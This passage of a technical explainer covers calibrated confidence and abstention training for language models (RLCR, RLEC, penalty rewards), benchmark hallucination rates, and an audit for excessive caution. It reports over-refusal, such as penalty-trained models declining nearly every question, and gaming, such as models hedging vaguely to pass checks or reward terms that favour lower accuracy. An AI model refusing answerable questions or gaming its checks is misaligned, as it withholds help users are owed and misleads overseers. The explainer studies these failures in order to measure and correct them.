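RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lost less than a percentage point of accuracy. It also did slightly better than adding a second model of the same size, which costs more to train and run. When trained on mathematics instead, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.10 there, compared with 0.26 for the right-or-wrong reward, and accuracy was almost the same.

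Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but its responses were less than half as long. A developer who needs short responses could therefore omit the analysis and keep most of the improvement.

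The main weakness is on unfamiliar questions, where the average calibration error is still large, at 0.21. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. When the team sampled several answers to the same question and added up the confidence in each distinct answer, the total often exceeded 100% on unfamiliar question sets.

### Why being correct needs extra weight

A reward for calibration alone can make a model less accurate. Che and colleagues examine the general reward

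wY + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where w is the weight on being correct. The best stated confidence is p whatever the weight, because the first term doesn't depend on c. With c = p, the expected reward is

1 + (w − 1)p + p².

With w = 0, only the Brier score remains, and the expected reward is 1 − p + p². On a question it answers correctly 30% of the time, the model then earns 0.79 on average. If its accuracy falls to 10% and it reports this honestly, it earns 0.91. Training therefore pushes accuracy down on every question where p is below one half, and these are often the questions where the model most needs to improve.

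With w = 1, which gives the RLCR reward plus a constant, higher accuracy always earns more, but the incentive to improve disappears when the model is always wrong on a question and reports zero confidence. If its accuracy p then rises to 1% and it reports this correctly, the expected reward rises by only 0.0001. With w = 2, the reward rises by about 0.01. Che and colleagues recommend a weight above 1 because it keeps some incentive to improve at every level of accuracy. RLCR nevertheless kept its accuracy with a weight of 1, so the lack of incentive at zero accuracy may matter little unless the training includes many questions that the model almost never gets right.

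The scoring rule matters too. Damani and colleagues prove that a weight of 1 works with the Brier score but not with the logarithmic score, which has no lower limit. With the logarithmic score, a model would earn more on average by giving an answer sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence than by giving an answer less than about 65% likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly.

Che and colleagues trained models with w = 2 on the same mix of questions that had made penalty-trained models refuse nearly everything. The model could not refuse during training, so it always generated answers to learn from. They applied the threshold of about 82%, for L = 4.5, only after training. Over three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. A single run with the 7B model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

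A linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal state, estimated these models' confidence from the question. The models did not write their confidence as a number. At the start, the probe allowed answers to only 47% of a set of questions that the model got right more than 90% of the time. The results support keeping abstention out of training, but they don't show that written confidence would work as well in the same setting.

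Che and colleagues also warn against building the threshold t back into the reward. If every confidence below t earns the same score, the reward gives no signal for correcting the model's confidence in that range. In their simulations, the learned confidence moved to the threshold.

### Putting the threshold in the training prompt

The other approach keeps abstention as a choice but tells the model which threshold to use. Wu and colleagues drew a random threshold t between 0 and 1 for each training question, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty to t/(1 − t). The model learned to abstain, but its refusal rate was about the same at every threshold, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where it should always answer. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noise from training on so many thresholds at once.

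Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success. They trained a single model on MATH, with a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose steadily with the penalty, but by only 8 percentage points in total, compared with 34 across their separately trained models. A model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better than the one trained with varying penalties.

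That comparison suggests an explanation. A model that ignores the penalty in the prompt has the same expected reward as if every question had the average penalty. It can therefore improve a lot by learning one moderate level of caution, and has less to gain from learning to adjust that level to the stated penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues suspect that training finds the simpler, fixed level first.

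### How RLEC got one model to adjust

He and colleagues succeeded in October 2026 with a method they call RLEC (reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets). They attribute the earlier failure to GRPO dividing by the spread of rewards in each group. This removes the effect of the penalty's size in any group with only two kinds of outcome, as the previous section explained. When they repeated Wu and colleagues' method, groups with two outcomes were common, groups with all three were rare, and in many groups every response earned the same reward. Doubling the group size to 16 did not help.

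RLEC leaves out the division, but large penalties can then dominate training. The method therefore extends the earlier rescaling by 1 − t. It multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ, where b controls how strongly it shrinks the rewards at high thresholds:

| Threshold (t) | Correct, wrong at b = 0 | Correct, wrong at b = 0.5 | Correct, wrong at b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, −0.11 | 0.95, −0.11 | 0.9, −0.1 |
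| 0.5 | 1, −1 | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1, −9 | 0.32, −2.85 | 0.1, −0.9 |

Abstention always earns 0. The expected reward for answering is

(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹ × (p − t).

The first factor is positive for every threshold below 1, so the sign depends only on whether p exceeds t. The model should therefore answer the same questions whatever the value of b.

Although b doesn't change the best policy, it affects whether training finds that policy. With b fixed at 0, the model soon began to abstain more at higher thresholds, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b fixed at 1, the model barely distinguished between thresholds, probably because the reward gap between correct and wrong answers is then exactly 1 at every threshold, so groups without abstentions give the same training signal whatever threshold the prompt states. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, which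 gives a strong signal early and smaller updates later.

The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions, with thresholds between 0 and 0.9. On eight tests, raising the threshold in the prompt from 0.1 to 0.9 increased average abstention from about 19% to 49% and accuracy when answering from about 68% to 81%. The same change had little effect on models trained with a right-or-wrong reward, with L = 1, or with Wu and colleagues' method. On AIME problems, RLEC's abstention rate responded to even small changes in the threshold and kept rising as the threshold increased to 0.95, beyond the training range.

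This is clear evidence that one model can learn to adjust, but its 81% accuracy is still below the 90% that the highest threshold requires. The shortfall was largest on factual questions. On SimpleQA Verified, accuracy when answering was on average 38 percentage points below the stated threshold, counting the shortfall as zero whenever the model met the threshold. A developer can use the number in the prompt to make the model more or less cautious, but the number doesn't guarantee accuracy.

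Mohamadi and colleagues' training method already left out the division by the spread, so that division doesn't explain the weak response they found. Their prompts gave the penalty but not the threshold, which may have made the task harder. Their runs also lasted only 150 steps, compared with nearly 600 for RLEC, where the results for the highest threshold didn't separate from the others until around the middle of training.

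### RLEC compared with stated confidence

He and colleagues also trained RLCR models on the same questions and used software to apply the thresholds. In the table, the shortfall is the average amount by which accuracy on answered questions falls below the threshold. At a threshold of t, a correct answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t and abstaining scores 0. The table's score is the average over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. All figures pool the questions from the eight tests.

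| Model | Method | Accuracy with no abstention | Shortfall | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RLCR | 57.4% | 9.0 points | 0.235 |
| Qwen3-4B | RLEC | 57.4% | 1.3 points | 0.214 |
| Qwen3-30B | RLCR | 64.2% | 2.5 points | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-30B | RLEC | 64.1% | 0.1 points | 0.261 |

The small RLCR model's larger shortfall probably doesn't mean that it was overconfident. The measure counts accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing, so a model that met every other threshold but never stated 90% confidence would have a shortfall of exactly 9 points. The small RLCR model's higher score suggests that it was the more useful of the two small models.

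At 30B, RLEC's lead came mostly from HotpotQA and two tests of factual knowledge, SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience. Both methods scored below zero on the two factual tests, which is worse than a model that never answered. RLCR scored slightly higher on four of the five mathematics and science tests. At the same coverage, the two methods had about the same error rate, but RLEC could reach lower coverage. With only one training run for each setting, these differences are too small to show which method is better.

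The RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 10%, although the prompt allowed any number. A developer using it would get the same answers at thresholds of 81% and 89%. RLEC allows finer control, but its model doesn't give users a number they can read.

### Stated confidence compared with separate models

Mohamadi and colleagues compared an RLCR-style model with the separate models they had trained at each penalty. Both kinds answered the same MATH problems, and software applied the matching threshold to the RLCR model's stated confidence:

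| Penalty (L) | RLCR: correct, wrong | Separate model: correct, wrong | Lead of separate model in points per hundred problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7%, 11.3% | 88.5%, 11.4% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 87.3%, 7.4% | 87.6%, 6.3% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 80.9%, 5.8% | 85.8%, 6.1% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 80.9%, 5.8% | 81.8%, 5.2% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 42.7%, 2.6% | 62.9%, 2.8% | 18.6 |

Trained abstention was better at every penalty above zero. In theory the two methods should make the same decisions, since both answer when p exceeds L/(1 + L). Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that learning an accurate probability for every answer is harder than learning one decision, and that errors near the threshold hurt performance.

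Some of the gap comes from where the software set the cutoff. The RLCR results are nearly identical at L = 2 and L = 5, so the model rarely stated a confidence between those two cutoffs, 67% and 83%. When the cutoff rose to 91% for L = 10, the software withheld another 41 answers per hundred problems. About 92% of those were correct, so they were worth giving even at that penalty. Keeping the cutoff at 83% would have reduced the separate model's lead from 18.6 points to about 12, and a 50% cutoff at L = 2 would have reduced it from 4.4 points to about 1. The theoretical threshold is best only if the stated confidence is accurate, so developers should choose a cutoff by testing several on questions with known answers.

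In Che and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, penalty training made the models refuse nearly everything, while training on confidence kept them answering. Different starting conditions are probably the main reason. Che and colleagues chose questions on which answering everything would lose points at L = 4.5. On MATH, the model trained without a penalty got 88.5% right, so answering everything would still have earned points at penalties up to 5, and there was much less pressure towards total refusal. At L = 10, answering everything would have lost points, yet the separate model still answered about two-thirds of the problems, so an average loss does not always lead to total refusal.

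Both findings can therefore be right. If the model is already accurate enough for the chosen penalty, direct training can produce a better policy at that penalty. If most answers would lose points, training on confidence is safer. It also suits a developer who expects the penalty to change, because changing a cutoff takes much less work than training another model.

### What stated confidence measures

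Asking an existing model for its confidence has a different effect from training it to report its confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight released models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told that a second stage would follow. The second stage gave the model its answer again and had it choose between showing that answer to a user and saying "I don't know".

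Kumaran found that, across 46 combinations of models, tests and prompts, the confidence ratings separated answers the model later gave from those it withheld better than they separated correct answers from wrong ones. The average difference was 0.16, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

This could happen even if confidence were only a rough estimate of correctness, as long as the model used that estimate to decide whether to abstain. Kumaran tested this by removing the part of the confidence ratings that the probabilities of the answer options could predict. In the four models that answered without extended reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (a median of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Stated confidence therefore seems to partly reflect how willing the model is to stand by an answer, whether or not the answer is right.

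That is a problem for a developer who applies a threshold to a model's untrained confidence ratings, because the threshold may largely reproduce the model's existing behavior. The models in Kumaran's tests had not received RLCR training, which rewards a match between confidence and correctness. In the HotpotQA experiment, Damani and colleagues found that confidence separated correct from wrong answers at 0.69 on the same scale after RLCR, and at 0.50 after right-or-wrong training. Training can therefore make the ratings more informative, although at 0.69 many wrong answers still receive higher confidence than correct ones.

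### Allowing for a faulty check

If the training reward comes from an imperfect check, the model learns to state its chance of passing that check. With false rejection rate a and false acceptance rate b, the best confidence to state is

b + (1 − a − b)p,

the probability of passing derived earlier. Suppose the check rejects 10% of good answers and accepts no bad ones. An answer that is certain to be good should then carry a stated confidence of 90%, and one that is 90% likely to be good should carry 81%. A developer who wants a true threshold of 90% should set the cutoff at 81%.

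With a fixed penalty of 9, the same check would leave the model nothing to gain by answering, as the section on faulty checks explained. Training on confidence avoids this because the model has to answer every question, and the developer can move the cutoff if later measurements of the check's errors differ. If the check rejects good answers to hard questions more often, a single cutoff will still withhold too many of them, as a corrected penalty would.

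## Measuring whether a model abstains too much

A developer can count the questions a finished model answers correctly, answers wrongly and declines, but these counts don't show whether its caution is justified. That depends on how many of the declined questions it would have answered correctly.

Suppose the penalty is L = 3, so the confidence threshold is 75%, and two models take the same test of 100 questions. Each answers 54 correctly and 6 incorrectly and declines the other 40. The developer then makes both models answer the questions they declined. Model A gets 8 of the 40 right, and Model B gets 36 right.

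| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | 54% | 54% |
| Coverage | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy when answering | 90% | 90% |
| Score at L = 3 | 36 | 36 |
| Accuracy on declined questions when forced to answer | 20% | 90% |
| Change in score if it had answered them all | −88 | +24 |

Model A was right to decline, but Model B withheld 36 correct answers to avoid 4 wrong ones. The first four measures don't capture this difference, and neither does any other measure that uses only the three counts.

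### The forced-answer test

In a forced-answer test, the developer repeats the questions and tells the model to give its best guess every time. Wu and colleagues set two conditions for a model that follows a threshold t. The share of its answers that are correct must be at least t, and the share of declined questions it could have answered correctly must be below t.

If the model declines N questions and its forced accuracy on them is q, answering them all would change its score by

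N(1 + L)(q − t).

A model is too cautious when q is above t, but it may also be too cautious on some questions when q is below t. Suppose the model in the earlier example of 100 questions with four levels of confidence answers only the 40 on which it is 95% confident. It would get 32 of the other 60 right, or 53%, which is below t at L = 3. But those 60 include 20 on which it is 80% confident, and it should have answered them.

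The developer should therefore also calculate q separately for groups of declined questions, such as those on the same subject or of similar difficulty. Another way to group the questions is by how often the model is right across several forced answers to each one. The developer should then sort the questions with one set of samples and measure accuracy with another, because otherwise a few lucky guesses will make it look as if the model knows the answer.

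An instruction to guess can also make answers worse. To check for this, the developer can make the model answer every question, including those it answered voluntarily. If accuracy falls on the questions it answered voluntarily, the accuracy measured on those it declined is probably too low. Multiple-choice questions can make accuracy look too high, since some blind guesses will be right. Open questions are a better guide to a chatbot's behaviour. If the penalty also covers bad support, the model needs to support its forced answers too.

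Wu and colleagues also report a single measure that uses the withheld answers, the share of questions on which the model either answers correctly or declines when it would have been wrong. Model A scores 86% and Model B scores 58%. The measure counts a withheld correct answer and a wrong answer as equally bad, so it suits L = 1 better than L = 3.

### Accuracy against coverage

A curve of accuracy against coverage shows where a model should stop answering. The developer collects an answer and a confidence estimate for every question, sorts the answers from most to least confident, and calculates the accuracy of the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. For the calibrated model in the 100-question example, the curve passes through these points:

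| Coverage | Accuracy when answering | Accuracy of the added answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 95% | 95% |
| 60% | 90% | 80% |
| 80% | 82.5% | 60% |
| 100% | 70% | 20% |

The last column is the one to compare with the threshold. If coverage rises from c₁ to c₂ while accuracy goes from a₁ to a₂, the accuracy of the added answers is

(a₂c₂ − a₁c₁)/(c₂ − c₁).

At L = 3, the model should stop at 60% coverage, because only 60% of the next answers would be correct. The developer can mark the model's actual coverage and accuracy on the same chart. A model with 40% coverage and 95% accuracy is on the curve but has stopped too early, and a smaller penalty could correct that. A model with 60% coverage and 80% accuracy is below the curve, so it is declining the wrong questions. Changing the penalty would mostly change how many questions it declines, not how well it chooses them.

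Model B's accuracy is 90% at both 60% and 100% coverage, so its choice of questions to decline was no better than random. Some real models are close to random too. Wu and colleagues measured how well models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on BeyondAIME, the set of very hard mathematics problems used earlier. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.50, which is the level of chance, so withholding its least confident answers would barely have improved its accuracy. GPT-5 scored 0.71, and the 4-billion-parameter model they had trained to state its confidence scored 0.90.

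The area under such a curve is a common summary of how well a model ranks its answers. It doesn't show where the model stops answering, so it can't detect excessive caution by itself.

### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

The most current public figures come from AA-Omniscience, the test of factual questions made by Artificial Analysis. Models answer from memory, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Besides the net score described earlier, Jackson and colleagues report a "hallucination rate", defined as

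incorrect answers / (incorrect + partly correct + declined).

The rate is the share of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including any it declined, on which it gave a wrong answer. It is not the share of the model's answers that are wrong. A model that declined all 6,000 questions would have a rate of zero, the best possible result.

Very small models can also do well on this measure. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the leaderboard by Jackson and colleagues. A model of that size is unlikely to have known most of the answers, so it probably declined to answer nearly every question.

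A fairly low hallucination rate can also hide the fact that a model gives more wrong answers than correct ones. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, and Jackson and colleagues placed it among the more reliable models. But it failed to answer 84 of every hundred questions correctly, and 26% of those is about 22 wrong answers, compared with 16 correct ones, so its net score would have been better if it had never answered.

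The rate can also penalize a model for answering questions it would get right. If Model B answered everything, it would get 90 questions right and 10 wrong. Its hallucination rate would rise from 13% to 100%, even though its score at L = 3 would improve from 36 to 60.

### Results from autumn 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of the test. The firm removed questions that were too easy or already public, added new ones and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. The table combines results from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), its leaderboard *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which appeared on 17 November.

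| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 63% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 83% | 79% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 68% or more | 19% or less | 87% or more | 78% or more |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 68% | 22% | 90% | 76% |

The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracy, hallucination rate or net score, as are Opus 5.5's accuracy and Fable 5.1's hallucination rate. Coverage here excludes partly correct answers, so true coverage may be slightly higher. The GPT-6.2 Astra row is based on the assumption that the model is at least as accurate as Fable 5.1, since Artificial Analysis ranks only the newer Claude Fable 5.2 above it.

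Probably at least 78% of the answers GPT-6.2 Astra gives are right, even though its rate of 59% looks alarming beside Argon's 4%, and it answers many more questions than Argon. Whether answering more questions is better depends on the penalty. Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score, 46, but Fable 5.1 leads by 68 points to 48 with no penalty, and Argon leads by about 42 points to 2 at L = 3.

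Argon declines about half the questions, which could be excessive. The published figures don't include forced answers, but they allow a rough upper limit on the share of declined questions it could answer correctly. If Argon matched Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68% when forced to answer everything, it would get about 40% of those questions right. Declining them all would still be better than answering them at any penalty above about 0.7. Argon's abstention rate therefore seems reasonable on average at the test's own penalty of 1, though it may still decline questions on some subjects it knows well.

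*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, or about 40 wrong answers per hundred questions. On the same version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15% for Google's newer model, Argon, or about 7.5 wrong answers. Argon therefore gave 4 fewer correct answers and about 33 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. Argon may also have more knowledge than the older model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining more often.

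The quality of the questions also matters. When Artificial Analysis revised the test, Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51% to 50%. One possible explanation is that the old test marked some correct answers as wrong. A few such mistakes would make up a large share of a cautious model's errors but a small share of a bolder model's.

Models also get some credit in the overall ranking for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests in its Intelligence Index, giving AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and "non-hallucination" a weight of 5%. If non-hallucination is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model that declined every question would earn a third of the available credit for this test.

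### Unanswerable questions and needless refusals

Other tests measure the opposite fault, answering questions that have no definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, including questions with missing information, false premises or unknown answers. In tests of 20 models, larger models did little better than smaller ones. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training covers. This fits the "hallucination tax" described earlier.

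A follow-up, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), found that reasoning models internally recognise when a problem has no solution but often fail to say so. If so, a training reward could teach them to act on that recognition by abstaining. Both studies date from mid-2025, so their rates may not apply to current models.

To detect needless refusals as well, a developer should pair each unanswerable question with an answerable version, such as the same word problem with the missing number restored. The model should decline the unanswerable version and solve the other.

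Evidence about needless refusals is scarcer. The clearest cases come from training experiments, such as the Qwen models that collapsed into refusing easy questions they could still answer. Wu and colleagues tested released models on BeyondAIME, withholding answers whose stated confidence fell below a threshold, and found both too much and too little abstention. At low thresholds, the frontier models' withheld answers were right more often than the threshold allowed, and at high thresholds, too few of the remaining answers were right. Because software withheld the answers, these results don't show how often the models would refuse by themselves.

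In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact describes putting the same 22 everyday questions to leading chatbots daily for ten weeks. The main weaknesses in its summary are outdated information, missing caveats and unclear sources. Full Fact also mentions one model that "abandoned a coherent answer altogether". These findings suggest that needless refusal wasn't the main problem, but 22 questions are too few to estimate how often it happens.

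### What developers publish

System cards rarely give enough detail to judge whether a model is too cautious. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again by the next day. OpenAI said results normally vary by a few percentage points with the model version and test set-up. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items.

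Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 51% for the same model that month. The tests differ and may define the rate differently, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. Neither figure shows whether the model's abstentions were justified.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 is more useful because it compares the model's correct, incorrect and declined answers with those of Mythos 5. The two models scored about the same at L = 1, so if their answers were otherwise similar, Mythos 5's extra abstentions were not clearly excessive at that penalty.

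Developers also rarely disclose the penalties they use in training. An outsider who sees a model decline half its questions can't tell whether the developer chose a large penalty, the model underestimates its own accuracy, or a faulty check rejected good answers during training. The test prompt may also be responsible, since AA-Omniscience encourages abstention and most users don't. Outsiders can still run a forced-answer test and judge the model by their own threshold, but they can't tell whether the model is doing what its developer intended.

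### An audit procedure

A developer can audit a finished model in five steps.

1. **Fix the threshold.** Choose t from the harm that a wrong answer does and the cost of abstaining, and write it down before looking at any results. Otherwise it is easy to pick a threshold that makes the model look good.

2. **Measure the model as users will meet it.** Use new questions that resemble real ones, with the normal prompt. Record the correct, wrong and declined shares for each subject, and test unanswerable questions separately. People should mark a sample of the answers, including some that the automatic check rejected, to estimate its error rates.

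3. **Force answers to every question.** Compare accuracy on the declined questions with t, overall and by group. With 150 declined questions and a forced accuracy of 60%, the margin of error is about 8 points, enough to distinguish 60% from a threshold of 75%. Distinguishing 70% from 75% takes more than 300.

4. **Inspect the hedged answers.** Count a reply that avoids the question as an abstention, even if the check passed it. Count "probably 1773" as an answer if the question asked for the year. Then recalculate coverage and both accuracy figures, since a model that has learned to be vague may seem to answer nearly everything.

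5. **Adjust the penalty or the check.** The two accuracy figures suggest what to change:

| Accuracy when answering | Forced accuracy on declined questions | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above t | Below t | None on average | Look for subjects where the model declines too much |
| Above t | Above t | Too much caution | Reduce false rejections if they are common; otherwise lower the penalty |
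| Below t | Below t | Too many guesses | Reduce false acceptances if they are common; otherwise raise the penalty |
| Below t | Above t | The model declines the wrong questions | Improve its confidence estimates before changing the penalty |

The developer should examine the check before lowering the penalty, L, because a smaller penalty can hide a fault in the check without fixing it. If the check rejects good answers mainly in one subject, lowering L for every subject would encourage guessing in the others. After any change, the developer should repeat the audit with new questions, since a model adjusted to suit one set may do worse on another.
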